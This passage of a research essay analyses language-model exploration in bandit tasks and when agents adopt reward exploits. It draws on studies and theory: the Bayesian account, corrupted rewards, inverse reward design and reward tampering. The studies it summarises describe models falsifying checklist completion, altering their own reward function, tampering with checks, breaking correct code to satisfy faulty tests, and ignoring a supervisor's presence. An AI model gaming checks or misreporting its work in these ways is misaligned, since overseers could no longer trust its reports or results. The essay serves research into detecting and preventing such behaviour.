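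Newer models still have the problem. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that language models, including GPT-5 models, do worse than simple explore–exploit methods, settle early on poor solutions and gain little from being allowed more attempts. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), whose tests include Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol, finds that agents allocate noisy measurements poorly. The prompt did not mention measurement error, so a model that assumed the measurements were exact would have had no reason to repeat one.

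*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varied the names of the arms. The three arms gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, with no noise in the main comparison. The labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the rewards in the helpful condition, while the misleading condition swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The table shows regret, from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst), when the arms stood for clothes to recommend. UCB, an algorithm that ignores the labels, scored 0.15.

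| Model | Helpful labels | Misleading labels | Random strings as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Gemini did worse, with a regret of 0.56, when the misleading labels relied on knowledge of the world instead of stating a rank. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the effect on Qwen and OLMo is very large.

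### Whether the prior explains the lack of exploration

Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the labels as a departure from reward-driven choice. This is true for a bandit without meaningful labels, but a Bayesian agent whose prior comes from text should use the labels, because in most documents the item called "Highest" is the highest. If the agent is nearly certain of this, a reward of 25 from that arm will not change this belief, since the other arms' rewards are unknown. The agent will keep choosing the arm labeled "Highest" for the whole game even when it is the worst arm, as OLMo did.

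Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves the best strategy in an ordinary bandit unchanged, yet the models also explored much more when rewards were negative. In another test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms when that reward was below zero. A prior learned from text could explain this effect, because scores in text are usually positive and a negative one suggests a bad choice.

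Other results fit this explanation less well. Warning an agent that the labels might be misleading usually increased the number of arms it tried only slightly, though the warning should have greatly reduced its reliance on the labels. Statements about the coin likewise had no effect on Gupta and colleagues' base models. An ideal predictor of text would give such statements considerable weight.

Expert text could also discourage exploration by making a model treat its own past choices as if an expert had made them. Repeating an action should then make the model more confident in it, even if the rewards are poor. Schmied and colleagues' smallest model behaved this way. Their largest became less certain as the repetitions increased, so something else must explain its greediness, perhaps how it turns beliefs into actions. Replacing the true rewards in a record with flipped or random ones can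 show whether the rewards themselves affect the model's beliefs.

*Failing to Explore* found that splitting the budget into independent attempts and periodically summarising the history each improved results. Both would help a model that wrongly treats its own choices as evidence. In the bandit with the 0.6 arm, an agent that confirms its first guess ends up on the wrong arm in 21 per cent of games. If it makes three separate attempts and keeps the best, the figure falls to 10 per cent. But shorter contexts may also help for simpler reasons, for example because the model uses long contexts less reliably.

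The models in *Explore or Confirm?* ran at temperature 0, so they always chose their most probable output. A perfect posterior sampler explores only because it draws actions at random, so at this setting it would pull the 0.6 arm forever. Under-exploration at temperature 0 is therefore not evidence against the model's output probabilities representing a posterior.

A model that explores too little may still be doing Bayesian inference, but choosing a prior afterwards to fit its behaviour is not evidence that it is. A fairer test would measure the prior before play, by asking the model to predict the reward of each named arm, and then check whether its choices follow from those predictions.

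### Posterior sampling in explicit steps

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, build an agent that uses a language model to carry out the separate steps of posterior sampling, with an explicit belief about which decision process the agent is in. They distinguish this from having a language model implement a reinforcement learning algorithm by itself.

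They report that their agent keeps the strong exploration of the original algorithm, which other recent designs for language-model agents lacked. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) says the agent succeeds even in Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word from feedback on earlier guesses, without needing data that someone else has already collected.

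Spelling out the steps should add little if language models already acted as posterior samplers, so the benefit suggests that a model can perform each step reasonably well but doesn't combine them when it simply names its next action. This fits the gap Schmied and colleagues found between correct explanations and greedy choices. It is evidence that language models don't act by posterior sampling by default, but it leaves open whether their predictions come from something close to Bayesian inference. Success with the explicit steps can't settle that question, because the rule that connects belief to action came from the algorithm's designers rather than from training on text.

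## What the account predicts when an exploit raises the reward

A Bayesian agent treats the rewards in its context as evidence about the task. Whether it also tries to collect more reward depends on its training. Reward's roles as evidence and as goal are easy to confuse because networks such as Wang and colleagues' receive rewards as inputs and are also trained to increase them.

The difference matters when the agent can use an exploit, an action that raises the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted to measure. For example, a coding agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests could edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

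### Reward as evidence and reward as goal

Lee and colleagues' Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has rewards in its context, but its training loss depends only on how well it predicts the labelled action, so its goal depends on who or what chose the labels. If a person who understands the job chose them, the network learns to do the job. In one of Lee and colleagues' navigation experiments, the labels came from separate agents that had learned to maximise the measured reward. A network trained on such labels is trained to copy any exploit those agents found.

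The evidence can be comparisons instead of rewards. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong and colleagues give their networks only comparisons between actions or whole attempts, both in training and in the context. One version learns to predict optimal actions, as DPT does, so the argument for posterior sampling also applies to it. The ideal network weights each task by how well it explains the comparisons.

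The simulated comparisons between actions follow the Bradley–Terry model, which prefers one action to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their expected future rewards. In the bandit where arm A always gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 1 in 30 per cent of tasks and 0 in the rest, the annotator prefers B with probability 0.60 if B gives 1 and 0.35 if it gives 0. One comparison in B's favour therefore raises the probability that B is the better arm from 0.30 to 0.42, whereas observing one reward from B would raise it to 1.

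The networks that saw only comparisons matched DPT on navigation when given records of high-quality behaviour, using at most three recorded attempts from each new task. On a robot-arm task, a version trained without rewards or optimal-action labels did better than DPT. So an agent can infer its task without seeing any reward. But the experimenters generated the comparisons from a hidden reward function, so if an exploit had raised the hidden reward, the simulated annotator would have preferred the exploit. Dong and colleagues describe preferences as more robust to badly specified rewards, but these experiments don't test that claim.

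### When an exploit is worth trying

Suppose honest work always gives a reward of 0.6 per round. In a fraction p of the training tasks, an exploit gives a reward of 1 every round, and in the rest it gives 0. The exploit never achieves anything useful in any task. This is the same bandit, with honest work as arm A and the exploit as arm B.

For an agent trained on total reward, the earlier calculation carries over with p in place of 0.3. Over T rounds, honest work earns 0.6T, and trying the exploit first earns on average

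pT + 0.6(1 − p)(T − 1).

The second total is larger if T exceeds 1.5(1 − p)/p. The table compares this threshold with the behaviour of a posterior sampler whose training labels show the action with the highest measured reward. The sampler tries the exploit with probability p in each round until it has tried it once.

| Share of tasks in which the exploit works (p) | Rounds above which the reward-trained agent tries it first | Chance that the sampler tries it within 10 rounds | Chance that the sampler tries it within 100 rounds |
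|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 28.5 | 40% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 148.5 | 10% | 63% |

If the exploit works in one task in a hundred and the game lasts 100 rounds, the reward-trained agent never tries it, but the sampler tries it in most games. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the reward-trained agent tries it in the first round, while the sampler plays an average of 99 rounds without it first. Both agents use the exploit in every remaining round after one success and stop trying it after one failure.

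A penalty for failed attempts may not stop the reward-trained agent from trying the exploit. If a failed attempt subtracts c from the reward, the threshold becomes (0.6 + c)(1 − p)/(0.4p). With p = 0.05, a penalty of 1 raises it from 28.5 rounds to 76, so the agent still tries the exploit first in a 100-round game. The penalty has no effect on the sampler, because the exploit is still the best action, and therefore the label, in the same 5 per cent of tasks.

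If the labels follow the intended goal, the label is honest work in every task, including those where the exploit raises the reward. The ideal network averages the labels over its posterior, so it gives the exploit a probability of zero, both before any attempt and after a rewarded exploit appears in the context. The network can infer from the rewarded exploit that the checker is faulty, but the label in tasks with a faulty checker is still honest work.

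This result depends on accurate labels. Suppose p is 0.05 and the labellers mistake the exploit for good work in a fifth of the tasks where it succeeds. The network then starts with a 1 per cent probability of using the exploit, and one success in the context raises this to 20 per cent. If it samples its actions for ten more rounds, it will use the exploit at least once in 89 per cent of games.

### Predictions that experiments can test

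The account predicts that exploiting depends on p, how often the exploit was the best action in training, even if the architecture and test context stay the same. A sampler's initial probability of trying the exploit should rise in proportion to p. A perfectly trained reward maximiser should switch to it suddenly when p reaches the threshold, which should be lower in longer games. Real networks often fall short of Bayes-optimal play, so a gradual rise around the threshold is more likely. Just including the exploit in the training tasks should have no such effect if honest work always earned more reward.

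A single rewarded exploit should also change behaviour abruptly, and the change should carry over to exploits that tended to work in the same training tasks. Suppose 5 per cent of tasks have a lax checker that each exploit fools with probability 0.9, and the rest have a strict checker that each exploit fools with probability 0.01. Before any attempt, a given exploit works with probability of about 0.05. If one works, the probability of a lax checker rises to 0.83, and the probability that a second exploit works rises to about 0.75. Since this is more than 0.6, a reward-trained agent that can no longer use the first exploit would try the second even in the last round. If the first exploit fails, the probability that the second works falls to 0.015.

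The abrupt change alone is weak evidence for the account, because a learner that averages the rewards for each action would also change its estimate sharply after one result. The carry-over to other actions is more informative, because a learner with a separate estimate for each action would show none. A learner that generalises between similar actions would show some, but the amount should depend on how similar the actions are. On the Bayesian account, it should depend on how often the actions worked in the same training tasks.

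Instructions should also act as evidence, sometimes with the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose a ban on editing the tests appears in 40 per cent of the training tasks where editing works and in 10 per cent of the others, because designers tend to forbid what is possible. If breaking the ban has no consequences in training, reading it quadruples the odds that editing works. With p = 0.05, the probability rises to 0.17 and the threshold falls from 28.5 rounds to about 7. If breaking the ban reduced the reward in training, the ban should discourage editing. For a network whose labels follow the intended goal, an instruction can also change the right action, as when a user asks for new tests and editing the tests is therefore correct.

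The account makes its sharpest prediction at p = 0, where the exploit was never the best action in training. Suppose the exploit gave a reward of 1 by accident in a tenth of attempts in every training task, and now gives it every time. Each of these rewards has probability 0.1 under every training task, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule. After 50 successes in a row, an exact Bayesian would still expect a reward of only 0.1 from the next attempt and would go back to honest work.

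A learner that corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error would raise its estimate for the exploit from 0.1 to above 0.6 after eight successes. If it tried the exploit at random in one round in twenty, those successes would take about 160 rounds. The exact Bayesian has no reason to try the exploit, so an experimenter would have to put rewarded attempts into its context.

### Why a trained network may break the last prediction

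A network that adopts an exploit with p = 0 may have learned a broader prior than its training tasks imply. Raventós and colleagues found such a prior in regression transformers trained on enough different tasks, and Lee and colleagues' DPT went to goal squares that had never been goals in training. A network that has learned to return to wherever the record shows a reward would also repeat an exploit once the record showed it being rewarded.

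If the exploit was never rewarded in training, no training task could produce its first reward, so neither Bayes' rule nor the training loss determines how the network responds. A network's output probabilities are also almost never exactly zero. If the probability of trying the exploit is 1 in 10,000 at each step, the network will try it at least once in about 10 per cent of 1,000-step games. It might then respond to a reward that an exact Bayesian would ignore.

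Experimenters can't easily make p zero for language models. Text contains many accounts of people who cheated on tests or found loopholes, so a model may predict that an exploit will work even if its later training on rewards never included one.

Adopting such an exploit therefore refutes only the claim that the network performs exact inference with its training distribution as the prior. One could test for a broader prior by keeping the exploit out of training and varying how often *other* unusual actions turned out well. If networks adopt the exploit after fewer successes when more of those actions turned out well in training, they have a prior about unusual actions in general. An update rule whose step size doesn't depend on the training tasks would not produce this difference.

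### When a high reward is misleading evidence

In the example, the network with accurate labels avoids the exploit because its training tasks included the exploit without labelling it as the correct action. A new exploit is harder to recognise, since a high reward from an unfamiliar action could mean that the agent has found a better way to do the job. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model this problem by giving each state a true reward and using a corruption function to turn it into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

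If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee good results. Every true reward function can be paired with a reversed one in which the good states are bad, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. Any true reward the agent gains under one function is lost under the other. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

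They then compare two Bayesian agents on easier problems, in which only a few states are corrupt, many states have high rewards, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. One agent maximises the reward it expects to observe. The other maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. On some of these problems, both agents still have an average long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per round, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

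An agent that cares only about true reward can still choose an exploit. Suppose honest work has an expected true reward of 0.6, and a new action gives an observed reward of 1. If a fifth of such rewards in training were false, with a true value of 0, the new action has an expected true reward of 0.8, so the agent keeps taking it. Seeing more rewards of 1 doesn't change this estimate, because they are equally likely whether the reward is true or false. The agent would prefer honest work only if more than 40 per cent of such rewards in training had been false.

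That choice is correct on average over the training tasks, but it fails in the one-fifth of tasks where the reward is false. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is about the worst task, while a Bayesian agent maximises an average, so treating reward as evidence may still be useful. The theorem shows that the benefit depends on whether the agent's prior and evidence can identify false rewards.

Measuring regret raises a related problem. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that replacing the hidden true reward with its expected value given the evidence preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret. In the example, the agent collects an expected 0.8 per round and appears to have no regret, but it loses 0.6 per round in the tasks where the reward is false.

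Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, three states are enough, because at least two of them will show the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observations to check a falsely high reward against.

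For an in-context agent, the equivalent would be a context that includes judgements that don't depend on the corrupted measure, such as a reviewer's comment on the edited tests. The comparisons in Dong and colleagues' method could provide these judgements, as long as the person comparing two attempts looks at the work and not just the test score.

Learning from a person's behaviour can go wrong in the same way as learning from rewards. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent always sees a person choose the same action in one of two states. Either the person prefers that state, or the agent's perception is faulty there. Both explanations predict the same observations, so the agent can only follow the one its prior favours.

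Everitt and colleagues also consider quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per round. The method gives little protection if exploits are the only source of very high rewards. Posterior sampling is also random, but its randomness disappears once the posterior settles on one task, so it doesn't give the agent this protection.

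### Inferring what the designer meant

An agent can also treat the written reward rule itself as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rules that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a given rule is proportional to

exp(β × expected true reward from following that rule in the training environment),

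where β measures how good the designer is at writing rules. The agent combines this likelihood with a prior to infer the true reward.

Their example is a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer's rule doesn't mention it. On that map, a true reward that heavily penalises lava would favour the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The rule is equally likely under both, so it doesn't change the agent's prior beliefs about lava. Similarly, if nobody could edit the tests in the environments the coding agent's designer considered, a reward for passing them is no evidence of whether the designer would accept edited tests.

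Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself prevent the exploit. Suppose crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. Its expected value is 0, so an agent that maximises expected reward will cross it whenever that shortens the route. A posterior sampler will draw +10 half the time and head straight for the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. Their agent samples several possible true rewards and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples.

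In their tests, this agent entered lava less often than one that followed the written rule literally. It also handled a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but at test time some lava cells gave target readings on one sensor and grass readings on the other. The agent went to a target that gave target readings on both. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent did worse because a classifier with no category for lava can label it as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a different reason for the agent that infers the true reward: its inference used the classifier's output, a non-linear transformation of the raw observations, which made it harder to find the right uncertainty about the reward.

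Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from a giant pot of gold. They also say the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward, so it shares the in-context agent's difficulty with tasks outside its prior. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lets the set of possible true rewards differ from the set of rules the designer can write. This helps if the designer's goal is hard to write as a rule, but the agent still needs a prior that covers that goal.

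A network could learn this kind of inference in context if its training tasks included some whose written rules departed from the intended goal but whose labels followed it. Training on the measured reward wouldn't teach it, because the literal reading would always give a lower loss.

### The reward signal as a possible goal

Suppose people press a button to send an agent a reward whenever a room is clean. The agent might conclude that its goal is to keep the room clean, or that its goal is to receive the signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations can never rule out the second possibility. The agent then has an incentive to take control of the signal.

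Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to earning full reward by pressing the button itself, and honest cleaning earns 0.6. Trying the button is worthwhile if more than 148.5 rounds remain. If the agent presses it in a dirty room and treats the reward it receives as the final measure of success, the result confirms that pressing the button works. The argument therefore needs an agent with a long enough horizon and a prior that doesn't rule out the exploit, since an agent lacking either wouldn't try it.

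Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion depends on a few assumptions about an advanced agent with a learned goal. They also have concerns about several proposed remedies, including short planning horizons, quantilisation, risk aversion and learning goals from human behaviour. They argue in an article for The Decoder that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. This is a much stronger claim than that the agent's goal is ambiguous, since the agent must also be able to take control of its reward and have reason to keep people from interfering.

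*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an agent that treats reward signals as evidence of some hidden value. It argues that such an agent wouldn't press the button itself, because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own goal. It compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know where it comes from.

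The two arguments differ in what they assume about the agent's goal. If a reward in a dirty room counts as success, pressing the button achieves the goal. If it counts only as evidence about whether the room is clean, an agent that can see the dirt and knows it pressed the button learns nothing from the reward. De Font-Reaulx's agent is therefore safe from exploits it recognises, but Everitt and colleagues' results still apply to those it doesn't. He accepts that learning can fail if the signal is systematically misleading, and gives the example of an agent whose hidden goal is healthy eating but whose reward signal is sugar.

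Another objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. The forum post *Reward Function Design* points out that agents with a learned value function generally use it, rather than the reward, to judge plans they haven't yet carried out. Training makes the two agree on familiar situations, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones. An agent that has never controlled its own reward might give a low value to a plan for doing so, even though the plan would earn a great deal of reward. It might also give a high value to another plan that earns nothing. If this objection is right, the agent's behaviour is harder to predict but not necessarily safe.

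Some critics also ask whether models get reward in any meaningful sense, which Cohen discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In many systems, only the training algorithm uses the reward, and the network that chooses actions never receives it. This objection applies less to in-context agents such as those of Wang and colleagues, which receive every reward as an input. If one of these agents presses the button by accident, the result appears in its context and can change its next action without changing its weights.

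## Experiments in which language models find exploits in context

Several groups have measured how often language models with fixed weights use exploits and what changes that rate. None set out to test the Bayesian account. They didn't measure the models' beliefs or vary how often exploits had been rewarded in training, so any match between their results and the account's predictions is post hoc.

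Suppose a model works honestly, gets several low rewards and then uses an exploit. It may have inferred that it is in a task where only the exploit pays. It may instead have applied a general update rule, lowering its estimate of the reward for honest work after each failure until another option had a higher estimate. Or training may have given it a habit of using exploits in certain situations, which the context only triggers. These explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes the context.

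| Change to the context | Inference about the task | Reward-driven update | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the repeated attempts but hide the rewards | Fewer exploits | Fewer exploits | About as many |
| After one rewarded exploit, block it and offer another | More use of the second if both worked in the same training tasks | Little change | Little change |
| Reorder the same feedback on a fixed task | No change | Latest feedback counts most | Depends on the latest trigger |

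The update rule in the table keeps a separate estimate for each action and gives recent rewards more weight. A rule that generalises between actions and weights all rewards equally would be much harder to tell apart from inference.

### Repeated attempts after a low reward

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks in which only an exploit could earn a high reward. In one, a user asked the model to confirm that every item on a checklist was complete. Some items were incomplete, and it was too late to do them. The model received a reward of 1 for making the list look complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, the model saw the reward, reflected on how it could improve and tried again with all its earlier attempts, rewards and reflections in context.

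With a single attempt, GPT-4o-mini never used the exploit in 10,240 trials, GPT-4o used it in 0.2 per cent and o1-mini in 1.1 per cent. With repeated attempts, GPT-4o-mini used it in 2 per cent of runs, and the rate for the other models reached as much as 97 per cent. Extra chances alone can't explain this. Even at a rate of 1.1 per cent per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce an exploit in only about 10 per cent of runs. (The estimates for the two o1 models come from just 32 runs in each of three repetitions.)

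Each run ended with the first successful exploit, so no model saw an exploit earn a reward before using one. The experiment therefore can't test the prediction that one rewarded exploit changes behaviour abruptly. The failures of the models' honest attempts and the request to reflect on them led the models to the exploit.

Failed honest attempts can be strong evidence about the task. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 per cent to a task in which only the exploit succeeds, and 99 per cent to a task in which an honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time. An honest attempt is 2.5 times as likely to fail in the first task as in the second. Five failures therefore raise the probability of the first task from 1 to about 50 per cent.

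An update rule also explains why the model stops reporting honestly, but not why it chooses this exploit over others. A habit could explain that choice. The request to reflect suggests that the honest answer was wrong, and this alone might be enough to trigger a false report. McKee-Reid and colleagues didn't test repeated attempts with reflection but no reward, so their results can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the request. Some false reports may also have come from confusion, because the models sometimes tried to complete the missing items themselves.

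None of these runs produced the most serious exploit, in which the model alters its own reward function. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on successful exploits from easier tasks. When those examples came from repeated attempts, the fine-tuned model occasionally altered its reward function in two of three training runs, even with a single attempt and no feedback. A model trained on exploits from single attempts never did, but two of its three training runs stopped early because they produced too few examples. Training that rewards exploits a model first found through feedback can thus contribute to the model finding exploits without feedback.

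### After the first exploit

To test whether models keep using exploits once they start, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted exploits in text games, where a program could detect their use. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten word-guessing games, with all earlier games still in context. The models often played several games before first using the exploit, but after that they almost always used it again.

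Persistence alone could be a selection effect. Suppose that in 30 per cent of runs the model uses the exploit in 90 per cent of games from the start, and in the other runs it never does. The overall rate is then 27 per cent, but the rate after an earlier exploit is 90 per cent, even though the model hasn't learned anything in any run. But the first exploit would then nearly always come in the first game, so the observed delays suggest that behaviour did change during the runs.

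This pattern is consistent with a sudden change of belief after a success, but also with the other explanations. A model that has found a useful file can look there again, and the smallest model tested by Schmied and colleagues repeated frequent actions even when their rewards were low. Making the first exploit fail would show whether its success matters. Blocking the first exploit after one success and offering an unrelated one would test the Bayesian prediction about carry-over.

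Roth and colleagues also varied the instructions in single games. Forbidding exploits lowered the exploit rate in all five models they tested, but not to zero. This drop fits the Bayesian account if the models learned in training to expect a penalty for breaking bans, but ordinary instruction-following explains it just as well. On the Bayesian account, a ban can also encourage exploits if breaking bans had no consequences in training, but none of the five models showed this effect.

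Promising a reward for winning or threatening to replace the model for losing made little difference to how often models used exploits, and Claude and Gemini exploited less under greater pressure. This isn't strong evidence against reward-seeking, because if winning and losing are the only outcomes that count, raising the stakes doesn't change which action gives the best chance of winning.

Harder games led to more exploits in most models. In the earlier example where an exploit works in 5 per cent of tasks, cutting the reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.2 per round lowers the reward-trained agent's threshold for trying the exploit from 28.5 rounds to 4.75. A posterior sampler's behaviour wouldn't change, because its training labels would stay the same. The increase in exploits therefore fits an agent that weighs the value of its options better than it fits one that samples a task. However,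 an agent following an update rule would also abandon honest play sooner if honest play kept failing.

### Code models given faulty tests

A failed test is more informative than a low reward because it shows the output that the tester expected. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested posterior sampling, studied how code models respond when that output is wrong. They used 184 programming problems with four visible tests each, and swapped the expected outputs of two of the four. A model wrote a program, saw one test that the program failed and revised it, up to eight times. It couldn't change the tests, so a model with a correct program could improve its visible results only by making the program wrong.

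The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct. RL stands for reinforcement learning, here on multi-turn coding.

| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B after RL | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
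| Qwen3 8B after RL that included faulty tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |

In most models, 40 to 70 per cent of the harmful changes produced a program for a different problem from the one stated. Special cases written to pass the faulty test were relatively rare. GPT-5 did most of the classification, and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples. Chen and colleagues think the models often concluded that they had misread the problem. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a change of belief about the task, because a special case would have been enough to pass the test.

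Such a change of belief can be reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a 10 per cent probability to having misread a problem and a 1 per cent probability to any given test being wrong. If a misreading would make a given test fail half the time, one failure raises the probability of a misreading to about 85 per cent.

GPT-5's later revisions are harder to explain this way. Its accuracy alternately fell and rose from one revision to the next. A correct program fails only the faulty tests, so GPT-5 sees faulty feedback whenever its program is correct. If it changes the program to satisfy that feedback, the new program may fail a correct test, and GPT-5 then changes it back. A Bayesian learner would take both failures into account and raise its probability that some tests are faulty. GPT-5 seems to have given too much weight to the latest failure, as would happen with a large step size in an update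 rule or a trained habit of fixing whichever test has just failed. All 879 of its harmful changes came from only 30 problems.

Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning increased the number of harmful changes from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 in R1-Distill 8B. It had a much smaller effect on how much accuracy the models lost over eight revisions. Qwen's loss rose from 4.0 to 5.5 percentage points, while R1-Distill's fell from 5.2 to 5.0. Greater programming ability may explain part of the increase in harmful changes, because the count includes only programs that pass all the correct visible tests, and a better programmer writes such programs more often.

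Adding faulty tests to the training contexts reduced Qwen's harmful changes from 855 to 85. When all the tests were correct, the model's accuracy still rose from 47.9 to 58.5 per cent over eight revisions, about as much as without the extra training. A fixed habit of trusting or ignoring tests can't explain both results, but inference about which tests to trust can. The earlier argument about accurate labels also predicts the improvement, because the reward in training depended on hidden correct tests. However, the model may simply have learned to check each expected output against the problem statement, which requires no probabilities over tasks.

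On a separate set of coding problems with ordinary tests, the extra training lowered Qwen's final accuracy from 38.0 to 37.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training made the model too cautious about feedback on unfamiliar problems. For R1-Distill, the same training reduced harmful changes only from 196 to 119, and the model's accuracy with faulty tests still ended below where it started.

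### Gridworlds without a stated goal

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In five of the nine environments, the measured reward can differ from a hidden score that tracks what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but didn't mention the goal, and the model's history covered only four steps. With so little evidence in the context, a model's behavior depends heavily on its initial assumptions.

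In one environment, taking a shortcut through a hazard reduces the measured reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut with or without a supervisor. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average measured reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. A model that had worked out the reward rule would have avoided the shortcut under supervision, so the models' behavior looks more like a general preference for short paths than in-context learning about an exploit.

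In another environment, an agent is meant to complete laps of a track but can also earn rewards by moving back and forth between two squares. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth and earned an average measured reward of 9.4, while a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and earned 24.1. A reward-driven learner that had tried both strategies would have preferred the laps, so GPT-5-mini seems to have settled too early on a strategy that earned some reward, as language models often do in bandit problems.

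Çağatan and Zhao then told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model, that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that the missing goal isn't the main problem, because the Thinking model reached 48.4 without a stated goal. But the two models differ in ability. Stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between their scores, so uncertainty about the task explains a good deal of the Instruct model's failure.

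A high hidden score can also come from a mistaken belief. In an environment that tests whether agents accept interruption, the Thinking model scored 41.3 out of about 40 because it mistook the square that shuts it down for an item to collect and went straight to it.

Training directly on the measured reward didn't fix these failures, and in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters it widened the gap between measured reward and hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were already good enough to find a strategy that earned reward quickly, and so stopped exploring before they found the intended one. Neither telling the models to explore nor adding a training term that encourages varied actions solved this.

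### Exploits without earlier rewards

A model can also use an exploit on its first attempt, before it has received any reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks such as processing data and searching logs. The tasks could be solved honestly, but the files also contained shortcuts, including ways to interfere with the checks. The instructions didn't mention evaluation or monitoring, and the models had no retries. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

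The models hadn't received any earlier rewards, so an in-context update from rewards can't explain these differences. They must come from what the models' weights contain and what the models found in the files. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which was later trained mainly on example answers, used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which was later trained only with reinforcement learning.

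Thaman calls this an association because all of the later training differed. The overall gap is too large to be chance, but the rates for individual groups of tasks are doubtful. DeepSeek-V3's rates are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, but a single exploit in a group of the stated size would give a rate above 1 per cent.

Reinforcement learning might have taught R1-Zero that exploits often work, which would raise the probability p in the earlier predictions. It might equally have built a habit of taking shortcuts. Telling these apart would require data on how often exploits succeeded in training, or a test that changes only the evidence about the checker. If the context shows that the checker catches a particular exploit, a model that infers the exploit's chance of success should use it less, while a model acting purely from habit should keep using it.

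Making the tasks harder without adding new exploits raised the exploit rate in every model, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be reliable on its own. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. This fits the threshold prediction, because the added difficulty made honest work less attractive relative to the exploit. The models had no rewards from earlier attempts to learn from, so they must have inferred the difficulty from the task itself or had a tendency to take shortcuts on hard tasks.

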